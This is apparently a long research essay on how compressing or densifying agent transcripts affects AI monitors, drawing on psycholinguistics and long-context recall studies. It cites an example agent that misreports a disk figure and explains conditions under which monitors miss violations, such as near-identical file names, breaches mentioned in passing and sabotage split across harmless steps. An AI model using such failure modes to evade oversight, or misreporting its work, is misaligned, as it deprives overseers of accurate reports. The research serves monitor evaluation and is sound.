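How reading difficulty rises with a word's unpredictability matters for text that leaves out predictable words. Levy and T. Florian Jaeger proposed in 2007 that speakers spread information evenly to avoid sudden peaks that would overload a listener. Linguists call this hypothesis uniform information density, and its standard example is a speaker's choice to include or omit the optional word "that".

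Suppose that in "The agent noticed that nobody had opened the ledger", the probability of a new clause after "noticed" is 1/16, or 4 bits of information, and the probability that such a clause starts with "nobody" is also 1/16, another 4 bits. The total is 8 bits with or without "that", but including "that" spreads them over two words, 4 bits each, while omitting it leaves all 8 on "nobody".

If effort is proportional to surprisal, the two versions require the same effort, and dropping "that" saves the fixed time for one word. If effort grows with the square of surprisal, the version with "that" requires 4² + 4² = 32 units and the version without it requires 8² = 64. So the hypothesis predicts that stripped text will be harder to read when effort rises faster than surprisal, or when a peak in surprisal exceeds what the reader can take in at once. The evidence that effort rises linearly with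 surprisal weakens the first reason to expect this difficulty.

Compressing text by removing its least surprising words makes surprisal more even across the remaining text, but removing words like "that" also creates new peaks, as removing "for" did in the earlier example. A linear relationship fitted to edited prose also may not hold for telegraphic text, where most words are surprising and the grammar is broken.

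### Nested sentences

Complexity can make a text hard even when its density is low. Consider this sentence:

*The file that the agent that the operator hired deleted held the ledger.*

It makes three claims in 13 words, a density of 0.23. Its paraphrase makes the same three claims in 15 words, a density of 0.20:

*The operator hired the agent. The agent deleted the file. The file held the ledger.*

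Few people understand the first version without rereading it. The dependency locality theory of Edward Gibson, a cognitive scientist at MIT, explains why. When readers reach a word, they have to connect it with the earlier words it depends on, and the cost of a connection grows with the number of new people, things and events introduced in between. A simplified count for the nested sentence looks like this:

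| Verb | Earlier word it connects to | New people, things and events in between | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| hired | operator | none | 0 |
| hired | agent | operator | 1 |
| deleted | agent | operator, hired | 2 |
| deleted | file | agent, operator, hired | 3 |
| held | file | agent, operator, hired, deleted | 4 |

The total for the nested sentence is 10, and half of it comes from the word "deleted". In the paraphrase, every verb is next to its subject and object, so the total is 0. Gibson's full theory also counts each person, thing or event that a sentence introduces, which adds the same amount to both versions. It also counts the unfinished connections a reader has to keep in memory. After "the operator", for example, a reader of the nested sentence is waiting for three verbs.

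Compression can therefore raise density and lower complexity at the same time. A notation with one fact per line, such as *Telegraph English*, packs more information into each token but has little room for nested clauses. A summary that squeezes several steps and two exceptions into one sentence raises complexity, even if it ends up equally dense.

Reading times support the role of distance in making text hard to read. Many Persian verbs consist of a noun and a general-purpose verb, which writers can separate, and readers can often predict the verb from the noun. *Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates* found that people read the verb more slowly when it was further from the words it depended on, mainly in sentences where the verb was hard to predict. Readers answered 93% of the comprehension questions correctly, and there was no sign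 that distance reduced their accuracy.

Nested points of view show a similar pattern, in which readers slow down before they make more errors. *Increases in Perspective Embedding Increase Reading Time Even with Typical Text Presentation* used short stories with up to five levels of who thinks what about whom. Reading time rose with each level from one to five, but accuracy fell only at the fifth, where some of the questions were arguably ambiguous. Stories with no such levels took longer to read than those with three. The researchers suggest that readers were less engaged or that these stories contained more facts, but note that existing measures of density could not determine which explanation was right.

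### Legal contracts

Contracts combine unfamiliar terms with complicated sentences, which makes them a good test of which of the two makes text harder to understand. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) first compared contracts with other kinds of writing, including newspapers, film scripts and academic papers, in a corpus of about 10 million words. Roughly 3.5 million of these words came from contracts, according to MIT News. The contracts contained far more passive verbs, unusual capitalisation, rare jargon and clauses nested in the middle of other clauses.

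The same team then tested 108 laypeople on contract excerpts with and without these features. Even experienced readers remembered and understood less of the excerpts that had them, and nested clauses reduced recall the most. The researchers conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the strain on working memory of connecting words that are far apart. If legal concepts were the main obstacle, simpler sentences should have helped little. Lawyers don't seem to like the style either. Gibson told MIT News that, however the researchers asked, the lawyers "overwhelmingly always wanted plain English".

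The experiment is useful here because it changes the wording far more than the information. But its results are about complexity, and they provide little evidence about what happens when a writer packs more facts into the same number of words.

In *Even laypeople use legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson ran two writing experiments with 286 people and found that those asked to write official laws used a more convoluted style. People who draft operators' rules for AI agents could easily slip into the same style. A rule with an exception inside a condition takes more work to compare with what the agent did.

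### How a transformer differs from a human reader

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text differently from human readers. Through a mechanism called attention, each token draws directly on all the earlier tokens in the context window, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. A transformer therefore has no buffer of four propositions. When it processes the deletion of ledger_2019.db, the rule about /archive and line 140 of the search result are both still available, however many lines lie in between. The network may not give them enough weight, but it can use them without first detecting a gap.

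People cope with dense text mainly by taking longer over it. A transformer cannot slow down at a difficult word, because every token passes through the same number of layers, whether it carries 1 bit of information or 10. If 40 facts take up 1,000 tokens, the network makes an average of 25 passes per fact. Compressing the same facts into 500 tokens reduces that to 12.5. Predictable words may therefore give a model extra computation for processing what came before. How much this helps a monitor is unknown, since many of those passes may do nothing useful.

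People and language models also differ in how well they remember a text when rereading it. In the 2024 study of surprisal and reading times, the researchers calculated surprisal with the first reading included in the model's context. The values dropped to nearly zero and no longer predicted how long people spent on each word when rereading. The model could repeat the text almost perfectly, while people who had just read it had already forgotten much of the wording.

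*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) describes training language models so that their surprisal values would better match human reading times. The match improved, but the models became worse at predicting new text and at other language tasks. Similarly, the symbol-heavy rewrites discussed earlier confused university students, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate. Human reading times are therefore a poor guide to how much density a strong monitor can handle.

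People and models both have to work out relations that the text leaves unstated. If compression deletes the "with" that joined four eggs to the muffins, they have to guess how the two are related. They also have to combine the same three facts to see that the agent broke the rule about /archive, and neither a large memory nor a wide context window does this automatically.

A model can partly make up for its fixed reading speed by reasoning at length before it answers. It can write out the rule, then the file's location, then the deletion, bringing together facts that were thousands of lines apart. This resembles the search in Kintsch and van Dijk's model of comprehension, and it takes extra tokens just as the search takes a person extra time. It also depends on the model choosing the right facts to write down, and a monitor that reasons for 2,000 tokens about the disk space may still never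 mention the archive.

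## Why human readers miss contradictions

Readers often take in both halves of a contradiction without noticing that they conflict. Detection has four steps, and the false disk figure in the file-server transcript shows what each one requires. The agent found the disk 94% full and later reported that it had been 80% full at the start. A reader who catches this has to:

1. represent both statements, including what each figure refers to;
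2. bring them to mind together, although other steps lie in between;
3. compare them, and see that they describe the same disk at the same time;
4. report the conflict instead of dismissing it as a typing error.

A reader's failure to report a contradiction doesn't show which step failed. In signal detection terms, a reader who notices a conflict but lets it pass has a strict criterion, while one who has forgotten one of the figures, or never compares the two, has low sensitivity. Psychologists have tried to work out which step fails and why.

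### Remembering both statements

In *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text*, Vosniadou, Pearson and Rogers (1988) tried to determine whether children miss inconsistencies because they don't retain the conflicting statements or because they have trouble comparing them. A child can detect a familiar falsehood by taking in one statement from the story and comparing it with existing knowledge, but a contradiction between two unfamiliar statements requires taking in both. Among 80 children in first, third and fifth grade, familiar falsehoods were easier to detect than contradictions involving unfamiliar facts. The difference disappeared in a second experiment, with 30 children, that controlled for familiarity. In both experiments, misses were related more to incomplete recall of the conflicting information than to difficulty comparing it.

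This suggests that children mostly fail at representation. But 30 children are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the recall result may instead arise because noticing a contradiction helps a child remember both sides of it.

Earlier experiments by Ellen Markman suggest a different explanation. *Realizing That You Don't Understand* reports that even 12-year-olds accepted a sizable proportion of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies. Yet they remembered the information when asked about it, could draw the necessary inferences, and were generally willing to question the experimenter. They probably failed at bringing the statements together and comparing them. The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers tested memory, since a direct question can prompt people to recall a fact they would not otherwise have thought of.

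### Missing a conflict between known facts

Adults can also miss a contradiction between facts they remember. *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) reports three experiments. In the first, people read more slowly when a sentence conflicted with something earlier in the text, and the slowdown continued into the next sentence. In the second, people who were asked to judge whether such sentences were consistent with the text missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the researchers turned those sentences into explicit questions, and people answered about as accurately for the inconsistent versions as for the consistent ones. So readers remembered the facts and could compare them when a question prompted them to. The slower reading suggests that they also registered the conflict at some level without becoming aware of it.

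Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, repeated the judgement task with pictures added to some of the stories. In one inconsistent story, Henry and Arthur watch some men play cards in a park, but after about 70 words of background, Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. In the first experiment, 180 adults judged whether each sentence was consistent or inconsistent. In the stories without pictures, they flagged 56% of the contradictory sentences, and 5% of the same sentences when the story was consistent.

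Those rates give a *d′* of 1.8 and a *c* of 0.75, a strict criterion. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the readers would have caught about 82% of the contradictions and raised false alarms on 18% of the consistent sentences. If the equal-spread assumption holds, more than half of the misses came from reluctance to flag. The task encouraged that reluctance, because only about one sentence in 31 was inconsistent, both practice stories were consistent, and the instructions told people to rate the first sentence of every story as consistent.

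Some readers may have reconciled the statements by assuming that the men played both games. Frick and Schüler asked readers afterwards which game the men had played. In the contradictory stories without pictures, people chose the game mentioned first 66% of the time and "both" 12% of the time. Even if every "both" answer came from a missed contradiction, this assumption would explain only about a quarter of the misses.

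Two further experiments used vaguer stories, in which the men played only "a game". A later sentence said that Arthur wanted to go back to the chess game. This was consistent with the story, but people flagged 25% of such sentences in one experiment and 27% in the other. They seem to have treated a missing detail as a conflict. This matters for compression, because a summary that replaces a specific name with a general term leaves out the same kind of detail.

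In other versions of the vague stories, the text conflicted with a picture of a card game. People flagged 42% of the sentences that conflicted with the picture, and 56% in the next experiment, where the instructions included an example of this kind of conflict. Both rates were lower than for contradictions within the text, even though the vague wording alone probably prompted many of the flags. When the text already mentioned cards, adding a picture made no significant difference.

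### The illusion of knowing

Readers who miss a contradiction can still be quite sure they understood the text. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) named and measured this effect in *The illusion of knowing*. In two pilot studies, students read a 1,600-word text about visual perception in which a late passage contradicted an inference from the earlier text. In the two studies, 92% and 95% of students were confident they had understood the passage. When the researchers interviewed the second group, nobody said they had noticed the contradiction but had not mentioned it.

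The main experiment made detection much easier. The researchers told 94 students that the texts could contain contradictions, walked them through examples, and let them read at their own pace with the whole text in front of them. The contradictory sentences were next to each other at the very end of each text. In one text, a sentence reported frequent fluctuations in voters' preferences, and the next offered an explanation for "this stability". Half of the students read only the final paragraph of each text, and the others read two introductory paragraphs first.

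The researchers also varied the wording. In one version, a phrase such as "this stability" referred back to the previous sentence. In the other, the last sentence presented the conflicting claim as new information by adding that people's confusion was "thus stabilizing political opinions". The table shows how many students missed the contradiction.

| | Wording that points back | Wording that presents the claim as new |
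|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 5 of 47 (11%) | 15 of 47 (32%) |
| Three paragraphs | 17 of 47 (36%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Adding two paragraphs raised misses from 21% to 49% overall, even though the conflicting sentences were unchanged and no farther apart. False alarms about the last two sentences of consistent texts rose only from 15% to 19%. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.8 for one paragraph and 0.9 for three, so the longer text halved the students' sensitivity. The criterion *c* rose from 0.12 to 0.43, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between consistent and inconsistent texts, which moves down as *d′* falls. Measured from the consistent texts, the threshold dropped slightly.

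Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives readers more ideas to connect the last sentence to, and many of those connections don't expose the contradiction. Students who read three paragraphs may also have paid less attention to each sentence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot separate the effect of length from that of information load, because the extra paragraphs added facts as well as words.

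Wording affects whether readers notice the contradiction because readers who see "this stability" look back to find which stability the writer means, and find fluctuations instead. When a claim looks new, they add it to what they know without checking the earlier text. The comparison is imperfect because the versions with new information were also longer and made a different argument.

Of the 29 students who missed the contradiction in the hardest condition, 24 rated their understanding at 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. Glenberg and colleagues think readers assume they understand a text until they hit a problem, such as an unfamiliar term or a phrase that refers to nothing. Similarly, in Kintsch and van Dijk's model, readers search their memory only when a new sentence fails to connect.

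### Information that looks unimportant

Readers also use grammar to judge which claims matter, and they check the others less carefully. In *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, Baker and Wagner (1987) put false claims in either the main clause or a subordinate clause of a sentence. For example, the claim that only humans have a liver was either the main point of a sentence or an aside in one about heavy drinking. In the first experiment, 32 students listened to the sentences and judged whether each was true. On average, they caught 16.0 of 18 false claims in main clauses and 14.6 of 18 in subordinate clauses.

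In the second experiment, 63 students read short paragraphs, rereading as much as they liked, and underlined anything false. After a correction for facts the students didn't know, those who read sentences with subordinate clauses caught 80% of the falsehoods in main clauses and 69% in subordinate clauses. Because the subordinate clause always came first, Baker and Wagner also tested whether position caused the difference. Other students read sentences that joined two main clauses with "and" and caught 78% of the falsehoods in the first clause and 79% in the second, so position was not the cause.

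In a later memory test, students recognised the false information about 90% of the time, wherever it had appeared. They had evidently taken in the subordinate clauses but checked them less carefully. The effect is modest. It also concerns conflicts with general knowledge, so it may differ for contradictions within a text.

The content of a statement can also make it seem unimportant. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (Baker and Anderson, 1981), 90 students read history passages with a contradiction in either the main idea of a paragraph or a detail. According to Baker and Wagner, readers noticed more of the contradictions in main ideas. Importance is only one possible reason. Readers also had more chances to notice a false main idea, such as poverty in an economy with flourishing farms and industries, because it conflicted with all the other sentences in the paragraph,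 while a false detail conflicted with just one.

Seeing one claim as central can also lead readers to neglect the statement that contradicts it. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements and then tested their recall. Many readers missed the contradiction. They often remembered only one statement or neither, or they explained the contradiction away.

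Otero and Kintsch simulated the results with a later model of Kintsch's, in which a reader first builds a loose network of ideas from the text and then settles on those that fit together. All readers give more weight to important statements, but in the simulation, those who miss a contradiction give them too much, so their overall interpretation or earlier beliefs override a statement that does not fit. This can disrupt different steps. A reader who loses the conflicting statement fails at representation, while one who invents a reason for it has both statements but sees no conflict to report.

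College students often explain away confusing passages. In an earlier study that Baker and Anderson describe, students identified only 38% of the confusing elements in a set of passages, even though they knew there were some to find. Many had inferred something that resolved the problem or had decided that it was too trivial to bother with. A person auditing an agent could do the same. After reading in one place that the disk was 94% full and in another that it was 80% full, they might assume the agent had checked two different disks.

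### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know Noah built the Ark. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes how people in their study answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, even after being warned that some questions might be faulty. The figure fell to 26.5% when people instead judged statements as true or false and the wrong name came at the beginning.

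People miss a wrong name only when it resembles the right one. Nobody in Erickson and Mattson's experiment missed the error when the question about the Ark named Nixon. People accept Moses in place of Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a similar illusion, in which people accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon.

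The best-supported explanation is that people compare what they read with what they know in two stages. They first check quickly whether the words roughly match, and they inspect the details only if they find a possible mismatch. Moses passes the quick check, unlike Nixon. This saves effort, since most sentences that sound right are right, but it makes people worst at catching the errors that most resemble the truth. In a transcript, ledger_2018.db could pass for ledger_2019.db in the same way.

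Warning readers to expect errors has mixed effects. Baker and Wagner describe a passage that misidentified Ronald Reagan as a former governor of Montana. Most of the readers knew that he had been governor of California, yet when asked to underline anything hard to understand, 24% noticed the error. A warning that some passages would contain false facts raised this to 51%. But in Baker and Anderson's experiment, the half of the students who were warned about inconsistencies noticed no more of them than the rest, perhaps because all of the students were already reading carefully for a test.

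### Does harder text make readers more careful?

If people miss errors when reading feels easy, text that is harder to read might help them catch those errors. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested this by printing the Moses question in plain black type or a hard-to-read grey script. Among 32 students, 88% of those who saw the plain type missed the error by answering "two", compared with 53% of those who saw the script.

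However, the script also made students worse at an ordinary question, which asked them to name the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. Correct answers fell from 88% in plain type to 53% in script. None of the students mistook it for a trick question, but more of them answered "don't know" or named a country other than Switzerland. Song and Schwarz conclude that difficult type makes people less willing to trust their first answer, which helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. In a second experiment with 60 students, the script reduced wrong answers to another trick question from 47% to 23%. Correct answers about Switzerland fell from 63% to 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

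One small replication found the same effect on the Moses question. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, tested 52 people online. When the question was in plain type, 92% answered "two", compared with 69% when it was in script (*p* = 0.04). The researchers did not report whether the script also made answers to the ordinary question less accurate.

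The broader claim that hard-to-read type makes people think more carefully has held up poorly when tested. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) combined the most famous experiment on this idea with 16 attempts to replicate it, and found no effect on how many problems people solved. Noticing a wrong name is a different task from solving a problem, so the two results are compatible. But the evidence that hard-to-read type helps people catch errors comes from two trick questions and fewer than 150 people.

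Findings about hard-to-read type are weak evidence about dense text. Hard-to-read type doesn't change the content, so readers who slow down have no more to process than before. Dense text gives them more to process in each sentence, which may use up any extra attention that the difficulty creates.

### What these findings predict for a monitor

These experiments varied properties of the text other than density. None of them gave people the same facts in fewer words, so none measures the effect of density. Each experiment still leads to a prediction that a tester could check on a monitor.

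| What the researchers varied | Evidence | Prediction for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Length and number of facts | Glenberg and colleagues | It misses more in longer transcripts, even when the conflicting lines are adjacent |
| Words that point back to earlier text | Glenberg and colleagues | It misses more when a conflicting claim looks like new information |
| Main or subordinate clause | Baker and Wagner | It misses more breaches that the agent mentions in passing |
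| Specific or general wording | Frick and Schüler | It raises more false alarms when names give way to general terms |
| Similarity of the conflicting terms | The Moses illusion | It misses more when two file names are nearly identical |
| Legibility of the type | Song and Schwarz | None, if the monitor receives the text as tokens |

Two of these effects could make compression harmful even when it keeps every fact. Readers take words such as "this" and "the" as a sign that something has come up before, and these are among the first words that a compressor deletes. "The agent deleted this ledger" prompts the reader to look for an earlier mention, while "agent deleted ledger" could refer to any ledger. Compression also removes repetition. If a transcript mentions three times that a file belongs to the archive, a monitor has three chances to connect the file with the rule. A compressed version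 may mention it only once, as Baker and Anderson's passages did with the false detail. But the compressed transcript is also shorter, which should help if length matters to monitors as much as it did to the students.

Some of these predictions are more likely than others to hold for language models. A transformer can draw on the whole transcript at once, so it should be less likely than a person to lose a statement altogether. It could more plausibly fail when comparing statements because, like a person, it can accept a rough match or overlook an aside. Singer and colleagues' results suggest a way to find where a monitor fails. When it misses a violation, a tester can ask it directly whether the deleted file was in /archive. If it answers correctly, it had the information but failed to connect it to the rule, and a more specific question in its instructions may help more than a more readable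 transcript.

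## How packing more facts into a context affects a language model's recall

A monitor has to recall three separate facts from its context to notice that the agent broke the rule about /archive. A transformer has access to the whole transcript at once, but it gives some parts more weight than others. Researchers have tested whether dense text makes the relevant facts harder to find, but they tested models that answer questions about a text, not monitors.

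### Attention as a competition

As a transformer processes a token, its attention mechanism compares that token with each earlier one and gives the earlier token a score for relevance. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For a token that holds the answer to a question, the weight is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *s*\* is the token's own score and the *s*ⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. Because the weights are shares of a fixed total, a token can lose weight even though its own score stays the same.

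The numbers below are made up for illustration. A needle (a fact planted in a longer text to test whether a model finds it) scores 8, ordinary filler tokens score 0, and tokens that resemble the needle score 6.

| Other tokens in the context | Weight on the needle |
|---|---|
| 12,000 ordinary | 0.20 |
| 11,800 ordinary and 200 similar | 0.03 |
| 5,800 ordinary and 200 similar | 0.03 |
| 11,600 ordinary and 400 similar | 0.02 |

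Turning 200 of the 12,000 fillers into lookalikes reduces the needle's weight by more than four fifths. Deleting half of the ordinary filler afterwards restores almost none of it, because the lookalikes account for most of the total. A compressor that removes predictable words and keeps every file name would have about the same effect as the third row.

A real model has many attention heads, each with its own scores, so a low weight in one head doesn't necessarily cause an error. Better training can also widen the gap between the needle's score and those of other tokens. If the needle in the second row scored 12 instead of 8, its weight would be 0.64. The formula shows how similar tokens could crowd out a fact, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

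### A direct test of density

The most direct experiment, in *Dense Contexts Are Hard Contexts* (Dettori, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), measured lexical density, defined as the rate at which a context introduces distinct information. A list of 212 different file names is dense even if none of the names matter, while a log that repeats one status line is sparse.

One study used three tests in which a model had to find a needle, a specific piece of information placed in a longer context. All three tests used contexts of about 12,000 tokens and controlled the needle's position, but their density differed. Models that were near-perfect in the sparse contexts retrieved the needle less than 60% of the time in denser ones. Because the tests could also differ in difficulty for other reasons, the study then varied the density within each test and kept its other properties the same. Reducing the density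 generally restored performance, especially when it had started at the high levels where models were failing.

The experiment tested only open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. They ranged from 9 to 685 billion parameters. It did not cover closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, for which earlier evidence is more encouraging. *LongIns* (2024) combined questions into exams of a fixed length, so exams with shorter questions contained more of them. Some models did worse on the exams with more questions, but GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o held up well.

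In both experiments, the length stayed fixed while the density rose, so the number of facts rose too. The results of Dettori and colleagues therefore apply more directly to an operator who compresses transcripts to fit more of them into one context window than to one who compresses a single transcript and gives the monitor nothing else.

Recall also seems to get worse with more facts when the question doesn't repeat the wording of the answer. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) filled prompts with independent facts and asked a differently worded question about one near the middle. Errors increased with the number of facts. Monitors often face this mismatch. For example, an instruction not to delete anything in a folder may share no words with the command that deletes a file there.

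Models can struggle with a prompt even when it is short. In *RELIC* (2025), models read an artificial grammar and had to decide whether it could produce a given string. They did poorly, even though the grammars had at most a few hundred rules and the strings at most 50 words, far less than a context window holds. The models had to work out which rules to combine and in what order, so the difficulty came from complexity at least as much as from density. A monitor faces a similar problem when sabotage is spread over several harmless-looking steps.

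### Length without more facts

If long inputs hurt a model's performance even when the extra text adds no facts, then making a transcript shorter could offset the harm from making it denser. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and irrelevant text in between. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding up three of 50 listed variables.

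In a separate test of recall, the model had to recite each problem word for word. When essays extended the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as in the short version. Although it could still retrieve the problems, its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, since essays might distract a model. Llama's score on the variable sums still fell by 48% at 30,000 spaces. When they put the spaces before both the problem and the question, with the two next to each other, scores fell by up to 20%. Finally, they hid the filler from the attention mechanism while keeping the distance between problem and question, and Llama's score on the sums fell from 97% to 47%.

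Closed models did better with the spaces. GPT-4o stayed at 100% on the sums and lost one point on the multiple-choice questions and seven on the mathematics. Gemini 2.0 gained six points on the mathematics. Claude lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its published figures may be unreliable because the rows for two unrelated tasks are identical.

Two of these controls are less neutral than they look. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, planted a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered 96–99% correctly. When Liu hid the same filler from attention, accuracy dropped to 48–54%. Hiding the filler leaves a gap of thousands of positions between the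 evidence and the question, and such gaps never occur in training.

Blank spaces also lower accuracy beyond the effect of length. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces. So the conditions that Du and colleagues designed as the purest tests of length seem to exaggerate its effect.

Du and colleagues' results with essays are harder to dismiss, because essays are ordinary text and the losses were large. Their models also had to calculate or reason, while Liu's only had to copy a number. At least in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, extra length may therefore do little harm to recall but more to reasoning, and monitoring requires both.

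### Statements that compete with the evidence

Liu also filled the same positions with sentences in the same form as the needle, such as secret codes for other nouns. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, mainly because some sentences gave a second code for the river, the noun in the needle. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models scored 97–100% when the context gave only one code for the river and 25–52% when it gave more than one.

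Part of that drop comes from the test rather than the models. Nothing in the context marks 4821 as the true code, so a model that picks arbitrarily is right half the time when there are two codes and a quarter of the time when there are four. The contexts of 2,048 tokens had about three rival codes on average, so the models' scores are close to what arbitrary choice would produce. A monitor should report two codes for one river as an inconsistency, but Liu's test gave models no way to do that.

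Sentences that had the same form as the needle but gave codes for other nouns made almost no difference. Their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the models' losses. But Liu measured this only up to 2,048 tokens, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival code. It is unclear whether hundreds of similar lines about other files in a long transcript would make a monitor miss the one that matters.

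The weight *a*\* from the formula predicted failures much better than length did. Liu measured it in the eight attention heads that gave the most weight to the evidence in a short context. Over 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of 1/*a*\* explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, compared with 2–8% for the logarithm of length. Errors on Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed rare until the weight fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. If larger models have a similar threshold, a monitor could make few errors as transcripts get denser and then suddenly start making many. Liu did not manipulate the attention weights, so low weight may accompany the errors without causing them. In contexts without a rival code, the logarithm of 1/*a*\* explained only 2–10% of the variation.

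*GenericAgent* (2026) argues for making an agent's context as dense as possible, partly because irrelevant content competes for the model's limited attention. In Liu's test, however, neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Deleting irrelevant text saves money, but it may improve accuracy only slightly unless the text resembles the evidence or the task requires reasoning.

### The number of items to process

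Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, varied length and the number of items separately. They gave 16 models batches of 2 to 2,000 short items and asked for an exact total, such as how many reviews were positive. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given one at a time. Success declined slightly between about 20 and 100 items and then collapsed. At 1,000 items or more, no model got more than 40% of the totals right, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 80% over all batch sizes.

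The researchers then padded each item with a few repeated sentences about grass and sky, which they labelled as irrelevant. This lengthened the average item from 136 to 326 tokens but barely changed success at each batch size. Over a wider range of batches, success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with total length (−0.37). Among batches with the same number of items, length had no significant correlation with success.

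The padding also tests density, although Chen and colleagues don't describe it that way. It cut the number of items per 1,000 tokens from about 7.4 to 3.1 without changing the number of items. If density itself had been the obstacle, the models should have done better, unless the extra length cancelled the benefit. But the padding was repetitive and labelled, so the models could easily ignore it, and the items themselves were as dense as before. Removing the small words from sentences changes the text more than padding does.

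Scoring exact totals also exaggerates the effect of large batches. Suppose a model misjudges one item in 1,000, no matter how many it sees. It would get every item right in 90% of batches of 100, 37% of batches of 1,000, and 14% of batches of 2,000. Much of the drop in accuracy could happen this way, without the model getting worse at judging each item. Some models did fail more broadly. When asked to list its judgments, Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 mistakes in the batches where it made any. A monitor searching for one violation doesn't need to classify every step correctly, so these scores overstate how many violations it would miss.

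### Short passages are easier to miss

Compression also shortens the evidence. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) tested how the length of the evidence affects seven models. The researchers hid a passage containing the answer among roughly 20,000 tokens of related but useless documents, and wrote the passage in three sizes. For a question about the location of a genetic variant, the small version was one sentence with the answer. The medium version added the database query that produced the answer, and the large version also added the rows that the query returned. Each size was enough to answer the questions when shown without the other documents.

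Accuracy on the biomedical questions rose with the size of the passage:

| Model | Small passage, no other documents | Small passage among the documents | Large passage among the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 77% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 98% | 74% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 48% | 73% |

Position also affected accuracy more when the passage was small. Gemini answered 94% of questions correctly when the small passage came first and 33% when it came near the end. With the large passage, accuracy dropped from 84% to 65%. The accuracy gap between small and large passages persisted in mathematics problems with up to about 75,000 tokens of other text.

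This is a problem for compressed evidence because compression tends to remove repetition. The large passage in the biomedical test, for example, states the variant's location in the returned rows and again in the answer.

But the experiment shortened only the evidence, while compression usually shortens everything else as well. Suppose ten evidence tokens have a score of 8, 200 similar tokens have a score of 6, and 11,800 ordinary tokens have a score of 0. The softmax formula then gives the evidence a combined weight of 0.24. The weight stays at 0.24 if a compressor halves all three groups, but drops to 0.09 if it cuts only the evidence, from ten tokens to three. On this simple account, a compressor does harm when it trims the evidence more than the text that resembles it. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence's share of the context changed along with its size, so they can't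 tell which of the two mattered.

Longer evidence does not always help either. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) gave models a worked example that closely matched the problem they had to solve, then padded the prompt by repeating the example or adding unrelated ones. Past a certain length, the padded prompts worked less well than the concise one. Repetition may still help when a fact is hidden among similar facts, even though an example that teaches a method may not need it.

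The effect of context length also depends on how spread out the evidence is. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) compared shorter and longer contexts across 6,550 questions and four models. The extra length lowered performance by about 0.9 percentage points more when the evidence was widely dispersed than when it was close together. That difference is small, but the evidence a monitor needs is often dispersed.

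### Do less predictable tokens take more work?

Compressed text contains fewer predictable tokens. Every token passes through the same number of layers, but a model may need a larger part of each layer for some tokens than for others. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how large a part is needed, which they call computation density, in 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Computation density is different from the number of facts in a text.

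One method for measuring how dense a model's computation is treats the model as a network of connections that pass information from one step to the next. For each input, it keeps only the strongest connections, starting with a small share and gradually adding more, and compares the reduced model's next-token predictions with the full model's. The computation is sparse if a few connections reproduce the full model's predictions, and dense if the error disappears only when nearly all connections are back. The area under the curve of error against the share of connections kept gives a single number per input.

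The density of computation varied widely across 5,000 short fragments of Wikipedia, with an average in the middle of the scale. Fragments that needed dense computation in one model tended to need it in others. Predicting rare words took denser computation than predicting common ones. In three of the five models in that part of the study, computation became sparser as the context grew.

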